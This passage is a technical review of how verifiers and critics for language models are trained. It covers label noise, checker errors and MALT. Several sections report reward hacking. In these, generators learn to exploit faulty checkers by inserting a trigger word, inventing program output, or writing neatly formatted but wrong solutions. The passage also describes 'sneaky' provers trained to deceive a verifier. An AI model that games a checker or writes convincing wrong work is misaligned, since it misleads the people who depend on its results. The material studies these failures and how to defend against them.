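Even for steps, the lenient rule may not be the best one. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, compare the completer's success after a step with its success from the bare problem:

$$C(s_t) = \frac{V(s_t)}{V(s_0)}$$

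Here *V*(*s_t*) is the estimated chance of success after step *t*, and *V*(*s*_0) is the estimated chance before any step is written. They weight the completions by their probability under the completer, whereas Math-Shepherd counts them. A step counts as valid if the ratio is above 0.5. On 1,000 steps marked by humans, this rule separated right steps from wrong ones better than accepting every step from which any completion succeeded.

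The ratio adjusts for difficulty. If the completer solves a problem 90% of the time unaided, a step that lowers this to 40% has a ratio of 0.44 and fails, though it would almost certainly pass under the any-success rule. If the completer solves a problem 20% of the time, a step that lowers this to 15% has a ratio of 0.75 and passes, though a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject it. MALT could make the same adjustment by dividing a critique's value by the refiner's success rate without a critique. No one has tested this on critiques, and the main tests of the verifier trained with the ratio measure final-answer accuracy.

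### Repairing the step labels

Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the labels from sampled completions and from the judge model gave the same position for the first error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 examples. The verifier trained on this subset was much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the sampled-completion labels, and about as good as the one trained on all the judge labels.

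Agreement helps because the two methods fail for different reasons. As a hypothetical example, suppose each finds the right position 60% of the time, independently, and when both are wrong they choose the same position a quarter of the time. They then agree on 40% of solutions (0.36 + 0.04), and 90% of those labels are right. In practice the errors will overlap more, because a subtle mistake can fool both the judge and the completer.

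For their released verifiers, the team filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge model. On average over the four datasets, it found the first error in 53.9% of the solutions with right answers but wrong steps. But it trained on more than four times as many examples as the earlier filtered verifier, so filtering is not the only reason for its high score.

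*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids using a stronger judge. The researchers first compared labels from sampled completions with the expert marks on ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early usually came from problems on which the completer had a low success rate. With a strong completer, labels that placed the error too late were most common on problems the completer usually solved, because it could repair the first mistake and failed only after several more.

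SCAN therefore trains mainly on problems that the completer usually solves. It treats every step of a solution with a right answer as correct, and samples completions only for solutions with wrong answers. Just before the estimated first error, it replaces hard labels with soft ones, divided by the completer's success rate on the whole problem. Trained on 197,000 examples, the verifier scored 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 of a verifier trained on human labels.

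Despite that average, SCAN's verifier has a weakness on Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems. It found more of the errors there than the verifier trained on human labels, but passed only 53.1% of correct solutions. SCAN also can't learn from the solution with 6 brothers, because it labels every step in such a solution valid. Ding and colleagues used ProcessBench both to study the errors and to compare settings, which may slightly inflate the final score.

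In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) correct the two errors separately. A small judge model reads each successful completion and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. They then trained the verifier in rounds, replacing a label with the verifier's own score wherever the two differed strongly, which raised the ProcessBench score to 57.4. The judge can catch only explicit corrections, so it would miss a second mistake that cancels the first.

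The table compares 7-billion-parameter verifiers from the Qwen2.5-Math family. The last two columns split the Omni-MATH results into errors found and correct solutions passed.

| Labels | Examples | ProcessBench average | Omni-MATH errors found | Omni-MATH correct passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions, Qwen team | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
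| Noise-aware training | 128,000 | 57.4 | 32.9% | 61.9% |
| SCAN | 197,000 | 59.1 | 37.8% | 53.1% |
| Agreement with a judge | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% |

Only agreement with a large judge comes close to human labels at recognising correct solutions. A likely reason is that a completer can fail repeatedly on a hard problem either because the step was wrong or because the completer was too weak, and a person or model has to read the step to tell which.

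In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with 565,000 solutions to problems with images. They used sixteen completions per step and the any-success rule, so a step from which the completer succeeds 5% of the time would still be labelled good in 56% of cases. They argue that steps with only one or two successes often behave like mislabelled wrong steps.

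But with one base model, raising the threshold lowered the score on a human-marked test from 65.12 to 64.26 when a good label required at least two successes, and to 63.02 when it required three. The doubtful group also contains right steps from hard problems, and a higher threshold relabels those as wrong. Choosing solutions that mixed good and bad steps and whose good steps had high success rates worked better. Training on the best 10% by this measure gave a score of 65.46, slightly higher than with the full dataset, while a random 10% gave 62.86. Another base model needed the best 25% to match the full dataset. Leaving out a doubtful label therefore seems safer than reversing it, though the evidence is from a different kind of problem.

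### The highest scores so far

The 72-billion-parameter version of the Qwen team's filtered verifier scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, still near the top among current process reward models. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter verifier that writes an analysis of each step after reading the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. It learned from a stronger model's analyses and human-marked examples. The highest score in their comparison is 87.9, from OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that was given only a prompt. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that human marks are particularly important for ProcessBench, where a verifier trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low.

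These tables contain few recent frontier models, so 87.9 is unlikely to be the limit. Using a similar balanced score, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) measured 83.9 for GPT-5.4 and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 on Hard2Verify, the set of step marks on very hard problems. Newer models have since replaced both.

Skill at judging mathematics doesn't transfer well to other subjects. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Process reward models, nearly all trained only on mathematics, did much worse on these problems than on ProcessBench. They tended to overlook errors, whereas general language models tended to report too many.

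### What this means for critics that write

The same blind spot for right answers follows logically from how MALT is trained. Suppose one critique of the solution with 6 brothers points out the miscount and another praises the work. If the refiner keeps the answer 2 after both, both critiques have a value of 1 and form no pair, and SFT teaches the critic to imitate both equally. A verdict reward makes this worse, because it favours the critique that approves. How often this happens is less certain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model behind MALT, was one of the twelve generators in ProcessBench, so the 18.8% rate on MATH is a reasonable first guess for its right answers on that dataset.

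None of these experiments trained critics on revised answers and then tested them against expert marks on steps, so we can only infer how much worse a critic's judgement becomes. The damage may be greater than with process reward models, because a refiner can start again, while a completer has to continue from a wrong step. The refiner can therefore more easily reach a correct answer despite a bad critique. But the damage may also be smaller, because comparing critiques of the same answer removes much of the effect of difficulty, which step labels leave in.

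A critic can also work through the problem before it gives a verdict. Zheng and colleagues think this is why the best prompted language models beat the process reward models they tested. A capable model might therefore keep judging steps well even if its training labels don't teach it to. MALT's base model scored low on ProcessBench, so it probably had little of this ability to begin with.

Agreement filtering is the easiest repair to adapt. A judge model would read both critiques in each pair, and the pipeline would keep the pair only if the judge preferred the same critique as the automatic label. If 40% survived, as with the steps, MALT's largest set would shrink from about 6,000 pairs to 2,400. The filter would remove pairs where a poor critique won by luck, but it couldn't add the missing lesson about the 6 brothers, because those two critiques tie and never form a pair. The judge would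 have to choose between them itself to create one.

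## What happens when the checker errs or a model is trained to satisfy the verifier?

The solution with 6 brothers ended at the right number, but a label can also be wrong about the final answer. This happens when the answer key contains a mistake or when the checker, the program that compares answers with the key, misses a match. For example, a checker that compares answers as text treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, even though they are equal.

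*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. At least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, most often written in an unexpected language, format or notation. Results also vary widely with the checker's settings, as four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

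False rejections are probably more common on MATH, where an answer can be a fraction or an algebraic expression, than on GSM8K or CommonsenseQA. GSM8K's answers are whole numbers, and CommonsenseQA's are options from a list.

Errors in the answer key are harder to count, because finding them means solving the problems again. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked model answers that earlier researchers had collected as wrong, and found that 16.4% were right. In about half of these cases, the key listed only one of several valid answers. They also checked 600 training examples in which the key is a database query, and had to correct 62% of them.

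### One wrong key, three sets of bad data

In MALT, a wrong key affects all three models because the program derives every label from the same grades. Suppose the key for Billy's problem lists 3 cans instead of 2. The table applies this key to the earlier invented tree, in which the generator answered 3.

| Critique | Revised answers | Value if the key says 2 | Value if the key says 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
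| C1: 6 siblings, no division | 2, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C2: "3 cans" is correct | 3, 3, 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C3: 6 siblings, 2 cans each | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every label reverses. In each of the critic's two pairs, C2, the false approval, is now preferred to a sound critique. In all four of the refiner's pairs, the answer 3 cans is now preferred to 2, and SFT trains the refiner on the three revisions that end at 3. The generator's answer is now labelled bad instead of good, even though it matches the key, because the critic and refiner usually corrected it to 2.

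This happens only if some revisions match the wrong key. If the key says 7 cans and no revision gives that answer, all 27 grades are 0 and the question supplies no training data. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* similarly reports that, in reinforcement learning, a wrong label has an influence only if the model can produce an output that matches it. The most harmful keys are therefore those with plausible mistakes.

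A checker that rejects right answers does a different kind of damage by creating preference pairs in which both outputs are right. If it rejects 10% of right answers at random, and all three revisions after a critique are right, there is a 27% chance that it rejects one or two of them, which gives the refiner two such pairs. If a third of the 67,500 critiques in the MATH trees had only right revisions, this would create about 12,000 such pairs, twice the size of MALT's largest preference dataset. Random rejections therefore can't have been this common unless the team dropped most of the resulting pairs.

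More likely, sibling revisions use the same notation for the answer, so the checker accepts or rejects them together. Gupta and Joshi report that checker failures do cluster within a question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of this. If the checker rejects every correct revision, MALT treats the question as unsolved and loses it. The critic's labels are harmed more if two critiques lead the refiner to different notations, because a checker that accepts one notation more readily then makes one critique look better than the other.

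### How much signal do random errors leave?

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer therefore gets an average label of 1 − FNR, and a wrong answer gets an average label of FPR. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

A perfect checker has a *J* of 1, and one that labels answers by tossing a coin has a *J* of 0. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500 for a rule-based checker, which rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its *J* is 0.896. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Its *J* is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502, so only about half of the original difference between right and wrong answers remains.

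If the checker makes random errors, a revision of a MALT critique with true value *p* gets a grade of 1 with probability FPR + *Jp*. As long as *J* is positive, a better critique still has a higher expected value than a worse one, but the gap between them shrinks. With three revisions per critique and the language model's error rates, 35% of the pairs formed by critiques with true values of 0.4 and 0.6 would have the worse critique labelled as better, compared with 23% for a perfect checker.

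Random errors also move MALT's threshold for labelling a critique good. With many revisions, *p* must be above (0.5 − FPR) / *J*, which is 0.56 for the rule-based checker and 0.33 for the language model. False rejections raise the threshold, and false acceptances lower it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how *J* affects GRPO training. In their model, the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Training moves towards right answers if *J* is positive and towards wrong ones if it is negative. They predicted that a positive *J* below 1 slows learning without changing where it ends. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for two epochs and flipped rewards at random.

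| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The untrained model solved about 12.8%. The results change direction close to *J* = 0, as predicted, but the two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ. The difference probably comes from the formula's division by the reward's standard deviation. When only 13% of programs are right, accepting 70% of the wrong ones makes the reward much more variable than rejecting 70% of the right ones, which leaves less than half as much signal at the start. The paper links the difference to its predicted speeds late in training, but those speeds favour the checker that never rejects a right program, and that checker did worse here.

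Random errors may do more than slow training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and found that the accuracy gap between training with and without these errors persisted even with many more samples per problem.

### Random flips and the model's own mistakes

The results of two studies of wrong labels in mathematics seem to conflict. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct.

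Zhu and Kang took supposedly wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed those that were actually right, and replaced correct answer keys with the rest. They then trained the same model on these keys with GRPO. Average accuracy over five benchmarks dropped by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

The results are compatible, partly because the largest losses come from different error rates. With half of the keys wrong, the best algorithm that Zhu and Kang tried finished about 3 points behind clean training on MATH-500, close to the 3.8-point loss that Lv and colleagues found with 40% of questions flipped. When Lv and colleagues flipped 50%, training collapsed. The comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differ.

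Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys also produce different errors. Flipping the rewards for 40% of questions gives a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 40% each, so *J* is 0.2. Sound reasoning is still rewarded on the other 60% of questions, and no particular mistake is rewarded reliably. A wrong key also rejects right answers, but it rewards only the wrong answers that match it. Suppose 40% of keys are wrong, and 30% of the wrong answers to those questions match the key. If the model is equally accurate on all questions, the false negative rate is 40%, the false positive rate is 12%, and *J* is 0.48.

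By that measure, wrong keys should do less damage than flips at the same rate, but *J* doesn't measure which wrong answers are rewarded. With wrong keys, they are mistakes the model already tends to make, and the same mistake is rewarded every time the question comes up. When every key was wrong, the model's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, because matching its own earlier errors was easy. Its outputs also became less varied, which left it fewer chances to find the right answer.

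The 72.02% also overstates how much the model learned from the flipped labels. Lv and colleagues rewarded another copy of the model for common reasoning phrases without checking its answers, and it peaked at 70.21% before declining. Most of the rise from 5% evidently didn't require correct labels. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated random flips poorly. Gupta and Joshi put its breaking point at 30%, where *J* is still 0.4. MALT started from the instruction-tuned version of that model, so the Qwen result offers little reassurance about errors in MALT's labels.

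Human mistakes in an answer key probably lie somewhere between random flips and a model's own errors, since people and models can misread a problem in the same way. On the database questions, five base models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. But 62% of those examples needed correction, while Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of GSM8K problems have serious errors.

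### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A learned verifier can replace the answer key as a source of reward for a generator, or filter the generator's answers before further training. In either case, errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, all of which share some feature, such as a certain layout. Its *J* is at first close to 1. But answers with that feature are always rewarded, so training makes the feature more common. If every answer ends up with it, the verifier accepts everything and its *J* is 0. A verifier that accepts a random 20% of wrong answers starts out with a lower *J*, but the generator cannot raise that rate.

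Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task whose answers can be checked exactly, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
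|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain word related to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

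Random errors usually did much less harm than false acceptances with a pattern, although OLMo lost 13.5 points from random rejections. When a polite word triggered the false acceptances, the models mostly wrote ordinary solutions and put the word at the start. Every answer then earned the reward, so accuracy stopped improving. When a programming word triggered them, the models wrote a short program and made up its output because they could not run it. Training therefore rewarded a habit that produced wrong answers.

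To separate such cases, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's *conditional advantage*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S_t* is the set of outputs with feature *t*, and *A\**(*y*) measures how much better output *y* is than the other outputs for the same question, according to a perfect checker. A positive *C* means outputs with the feature tend to be right more often than the rest.

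They then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-token phrase as the feature that the checker wrongly accepted. Common phrases led to collapse if *C* was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rarer phrases with a negative *C* tended to disappear during training and did no harm. An error therefore does the most damage when the feature is already fairly common in the model's answers and tends to occur in bad ones.

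The error rate before training doesn't reveal this. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo, probably because the checker pushed the model to guess consistently high or low. How reliably the checker made an error also mattered. When it accepted the programming word only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

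Systematic false rejections are less dangerous because the model can learn to avoid them. In the extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

### A process reward model as the reward

The deliberate errors make the mechanism clear, but real verifiers' errors follow patterns that nobody chose. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with GRPO, using either the answer key or the product of a verifier's step scores as the reward. The verifier was the 7-billion-parameter process reward model released by the Qwen team.

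| Model trained | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | answer key | 71.11% | 39.80% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | process reward model | 31.16% | 14.20% |
| 7 billion parameters | answer key | 92.33% | 61.67% |
| 7 billion parameters | process reward model | 92.00% | 61.00% |

The 71.11% and 31.16% figures come from two separately trained models. Gupta and Joshi print an arrow between them, which could suggest that one model fell from the first figure to the second. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much ability the training destroyed.

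There is good evidence that the small model learned to satisfy the verifier without solving the problems. In one test, only 1.7% of its answers were right, but the verifier gave them an average score of 0.51. Math-Shepherd's process reward model, which was not used to train the small model, gave them 0.03. One printed solution has neatly numbered steps but a wrong final answer.

The 7-billion-parameter model was hardly affected. Perhaps its solutions were correct often enough that high scores usually went to correct answers, but the experiment doesn't test this.

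Verifiers that write out their reasoning are not clearly safer than scoring verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which simple patterns fooled the reasoning verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while scoring verifiers resisted the same patterns. In another experiment on MATH, a language model judged answers as right or wrong, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. Most of the answers the judge wrongly accepted were empty.

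The rate of false acceptances does not always grow during training, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs pass. The rate did not rise in any family, and accuracy on separate tests stayed about the same as with stricter tests. Yet close to half of the reward for programs that passed only the weak tests went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated on a few problems, so an average over the whole dataset would hide them.

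### Better generators make errors harder to find

A verifier can become less useful as generators get stronger, even if no one trains a model against it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, prompted 15 language models to judge one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. To make the comparison fair, they used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer.

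They found that weak models often make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result reads like a sound solution.

The difference is large when the verifier is used as a filter. Suppose 80% of a generator's answers are right and the verifier accepts every right answer. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 93% of the answers that pass are right. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, 83% are right, barely more than the 80% without a filter.

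The fall from 68% to 17% comes from comparing different generators, so it doesn't show what happens to one generator during training. But it suggests that a verifier's accuracy on an early generator's answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy on a later generator's answers.

### When would this affect MALT?

Most of this evidence comes from online reinforcement learning of a single model, which keeps producing new outputs and is rewarded for whatever the verifier accepts. In MALT, by contrast, the critic never supplies a label, so satisfying the critic is not rewarded in itself. MALT also collects its data before training, so the models can't search for new ways to satisfy the critic. They can still learn any feature that wrong labels make more common among the preferred outputs in that data.

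The danger arises if developers reuse the trained critic to reward or filter a generator, for example on problems without an answer key. Filtering can select for errors even if the generator isn't trained on the critic's scores. If 1% of a generator's wrong answers have a feature that always gets the highest score, and all 100 samples for a hard problem are wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the feature and is ranked first.

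Repeating MALT's procedure would carry a smaller risk as long as the answer key is still used to label the revisions. New trees would contain the improved generator's subtler mistakes, so the critic could learn from them. If developers retrained only the generator, the old critic would meet errors unlike those it had learned to find. The effects of mistakes in the key could also build up over several rounds, because training on a wrong answer makes revisions that match it more common in the next tree.

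### Which remedies work?

One remedy for random errors is to correct the training signal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the reward is flipped and adjusts the update to cancel the average effect, much as robust DPO does for preference pairs. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. But when Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on answer keys that contained the model's own mistakes, it didn't help, even with the true error rate. Such methods assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a false reward. Rechecking the keys and correcting them did work.

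False rejections are easier to correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a system in which a small language model rechecks only the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. According to the survey, no one has reported how often the small model accepts wrong answers, which could matter more than the rejections it corrects.

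Egashira and colleagues tried to counter errors that a model can exploit by replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one in some training steps. Using the perfect checker in every tenth step overcame most of the harm where accuracy had plateaued, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the model kept the feature that satisfied the faulty checker and learned to combine it with right answers.

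Developers can also train the verifier on outputs that fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that this prevented all eight collapses in tests on two datasets. A new search still found inputs that made the retrained verifiers accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers, so the method fixes known weaknesses but can leave others.

Agrawal and colleagues use the process reward model only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, and rely on the answer key otherwise. With this rule alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.00% on GSM8K instead of 31.16%. Their full method, which also gives each step credit for the steps that follow it, reached 72.10%, only a point above training with the answer key alone. The gain was larger on the AMC competition problems, from 15.10% to 27.71%.

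This rule would suit MALT because a question whose 27 revisions are all wrong currently supplies no data. Such questions may be common, since the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model got every answer in its sampled group wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems. A verifier could rank the failed revisions to create pairs, and the answer key would still decide whenever some revisions were right. But these would be the hardest questions, where Agrawal and colleagues found that the verifier's scores matched correctness least well, so the pairs would often record only which wrong answer looked better.

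## How can a verifier be trained when there is no answer key?

Motwani and colleagues suggest using their procedure to train verifiers as safety critics, models that look for dangerous faults in another model's work. They think this could extend CriticGPT, the code critic trained on human ratings, to systems with any number of models. They did not test the idea, and MALT can't do it as it stands because all its labels come from an answer key. A proof often has no final answer to check against a key, an essay has many good versions, and no key covers security flaws in newly written code, so the labels for these tasks have to come from another source.

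### Letting the model label its own answers

The simplest substitute for an answer key is the model's own judgment. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used one model as both generator and verifier, with different prompts, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. For each puzzle, the model wrote eight answers and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, they counted an answer as right if at least 60% of the verdicts approved it and wrong if at least 60% rejected it, and discarded the rest. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of "right" and "wrong" answers.

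In a second version, the model revised rejected answers using its own feedback. Each pair contained a rejected answer and a revision that the model then approved. The table compares both versions with training on true solutions, for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The training puzzles had two or three islanders, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

| Source of labels | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion |
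|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Own verdicts, best of four thresholds | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own verdicts, with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| True solutions | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

Without any true labels, the largest model got most of the benefit they provide, while the smallest got almost none. Size isn't the only factor, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own labels, compared with 30.6% with true ones.

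The paper reports a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, but this compares all the self-labelled versions with a model that had two rounds of training on true labels. With one round each, the gap is 4 to 6 points. The two-round results also suggest that an answer key is most useful in the second round, on the harder puzzles. Training on the model's own labels for easy puzzles and then on true labels for harder ones gave 53.3%, the same as using true labels throughout. The reverse order gave at most 48.0%.

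The model also became a better verifier, although the training pairs contained only solutions. Of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model approved 26 right and 21 wrong, which is little better than guessing. After one round of training, it approved 31 right and 9 wrong. These were answers to training puzzles, so the improvement on new puzzles may be smaller. The untrained 1-billion-parameter model approved 16 right and 15 wrong, which probably explains why its labels were nearly useless.

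Most of the gain came from more reliably solving puzzles the model could already solve. After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%.

Qi and colleagues also trained on a collection of problems that includes proofs and open scientific questions, which is closer to what a safety critic would face. The gains were much smaller. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and did not improve on GSM8K. Those tests score final answers, so they don't show whether its proofs got better.

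### When majority labels collapse

For questions with short answers, the most common answer among several samples can serve as the label. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what this does to a model. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards this answer, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the current model, has its optimum at

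$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the model's most common answer to the question about Billy's sodas is 3 cans, which it gives 40% of the time. With β at 1, the probability of that answer rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction as long as the majority answer stays the same. The formula doesn't contain the right answer, so the model would become just as certain of 2 if that had been the more common answer at the start.

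Majority labels can still work well for a while. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. For example, if the correct answer is 4 and the majority answer is 3, an answer of 5 still correctly earns nothing.

Majority labels can fail when training runs longer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, and at first majority labels worked as well as true labels or better. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of MALT's model, failed by step 40 with the same rewards, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use them in MALT's procedure.

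Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable over 600 steps, but training on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues think that a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without shifting it in general. When they trained on 32 problems for which nearly every majority answer was wrong, accuracy on two competitions still improved, so an early gain is poor evidence that the labels are right.

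Even a small amount of outside checking helps a lot. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that rewards the majority answer only if a program can verify a formal proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with true labels. In another study, using true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose at random.

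### Planting errors

A developer who puts a fault into a piece of work knows that it is there. Much of CriticGPT's training data in 2024 was built on this idea. Contractors planted bugs so that raters could check critiques against known faults.

McAleese and colleagues found that people preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, so the skill carried over from planted bugs to real ones. The critics also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but invented more problems. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer problems.

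Planting errors in correct solutions could teach a verifier to catch faulty reasoning that still reaches the right answer, which MALT's labels can't do. For example, a developer could take a correct solution to Billy's problem, change the count of 4 brothers to 6, and adjust a later step so that the answer is still 2. This solution would pass a final-answer check, but the developer knows about the miscount and can label a critique that reports it as better than one that praises the work. For code, the developer could keep MALT's tree and score each critique by the share of its revisions that pass a test written for the planted bug. The revisions would also have to pass the usual tests, so that a refiner couldn't succeed by deleting the faulty feature. Nobody seems to have tried this with MALT.

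The label covers only the planted fault. The original work may contain others, so a critique that reports a different fault isn't necessarily wrong. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, especially if whoever plants them has a recognisable style. A verifier can also do very well on planted faults by rejecting work too readily. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Any test with planted faults therefore needs to include sound work as well.

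### Training against a deceptive solution writer

People are slow at planting errors, and a fixed set of errors doesn't get harder as the verifier improves. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model write the deceptive solutions instead. The generator, which they call the *prover*, plays one of two roles. It should convince the verifier in both, using correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

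Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution, between 0 and 1. A solution that fits the prover's role must always receive a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward must increase with *v*. A reward of 1 + *v* for solutions that fit and 0 for all others meets both conditions. A sneaky prover that argues for 3 cans and gets a score of 0.8 would then receive 1.8, while one that answers 2 would receive 0, however convincing it was.

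Training alternates between the two models. The verifier scores solutions, and it learns to tell right ones from wrong ones using a balanced mixture from earlier rounds. The prover is then trained against that verifier with reinforcement learning, on different problems. The experiments used GSM8K problems and models of various sizes from the GPT-4 family, with the verifier smaller than the prover.

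Over the training rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the sneaky solutions became subtler. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions that were easy for a small model to check were also easy for people to check. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct, but its solutions were easier for people to evaluate.

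The paper also analyses an idealised game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. It proves that this game has a stable outcome exactly when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted. The proof allows the prover to be any function, so it gives no guarantee for language models.

This method depends on an answer key more than the others do, because the key determines which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues leave training without labels to future work. The key also misses errors in solutions that reach the right answer. A solution with 6 brothers that ends at 2 counts as correct, so the verifier learns to accept it, and a sneaky prover isn't rewarded for writing one. For a safety critic, one hope is to train the verifier on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them, but the experiments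 covered only grade-school mathematics and don't test that.

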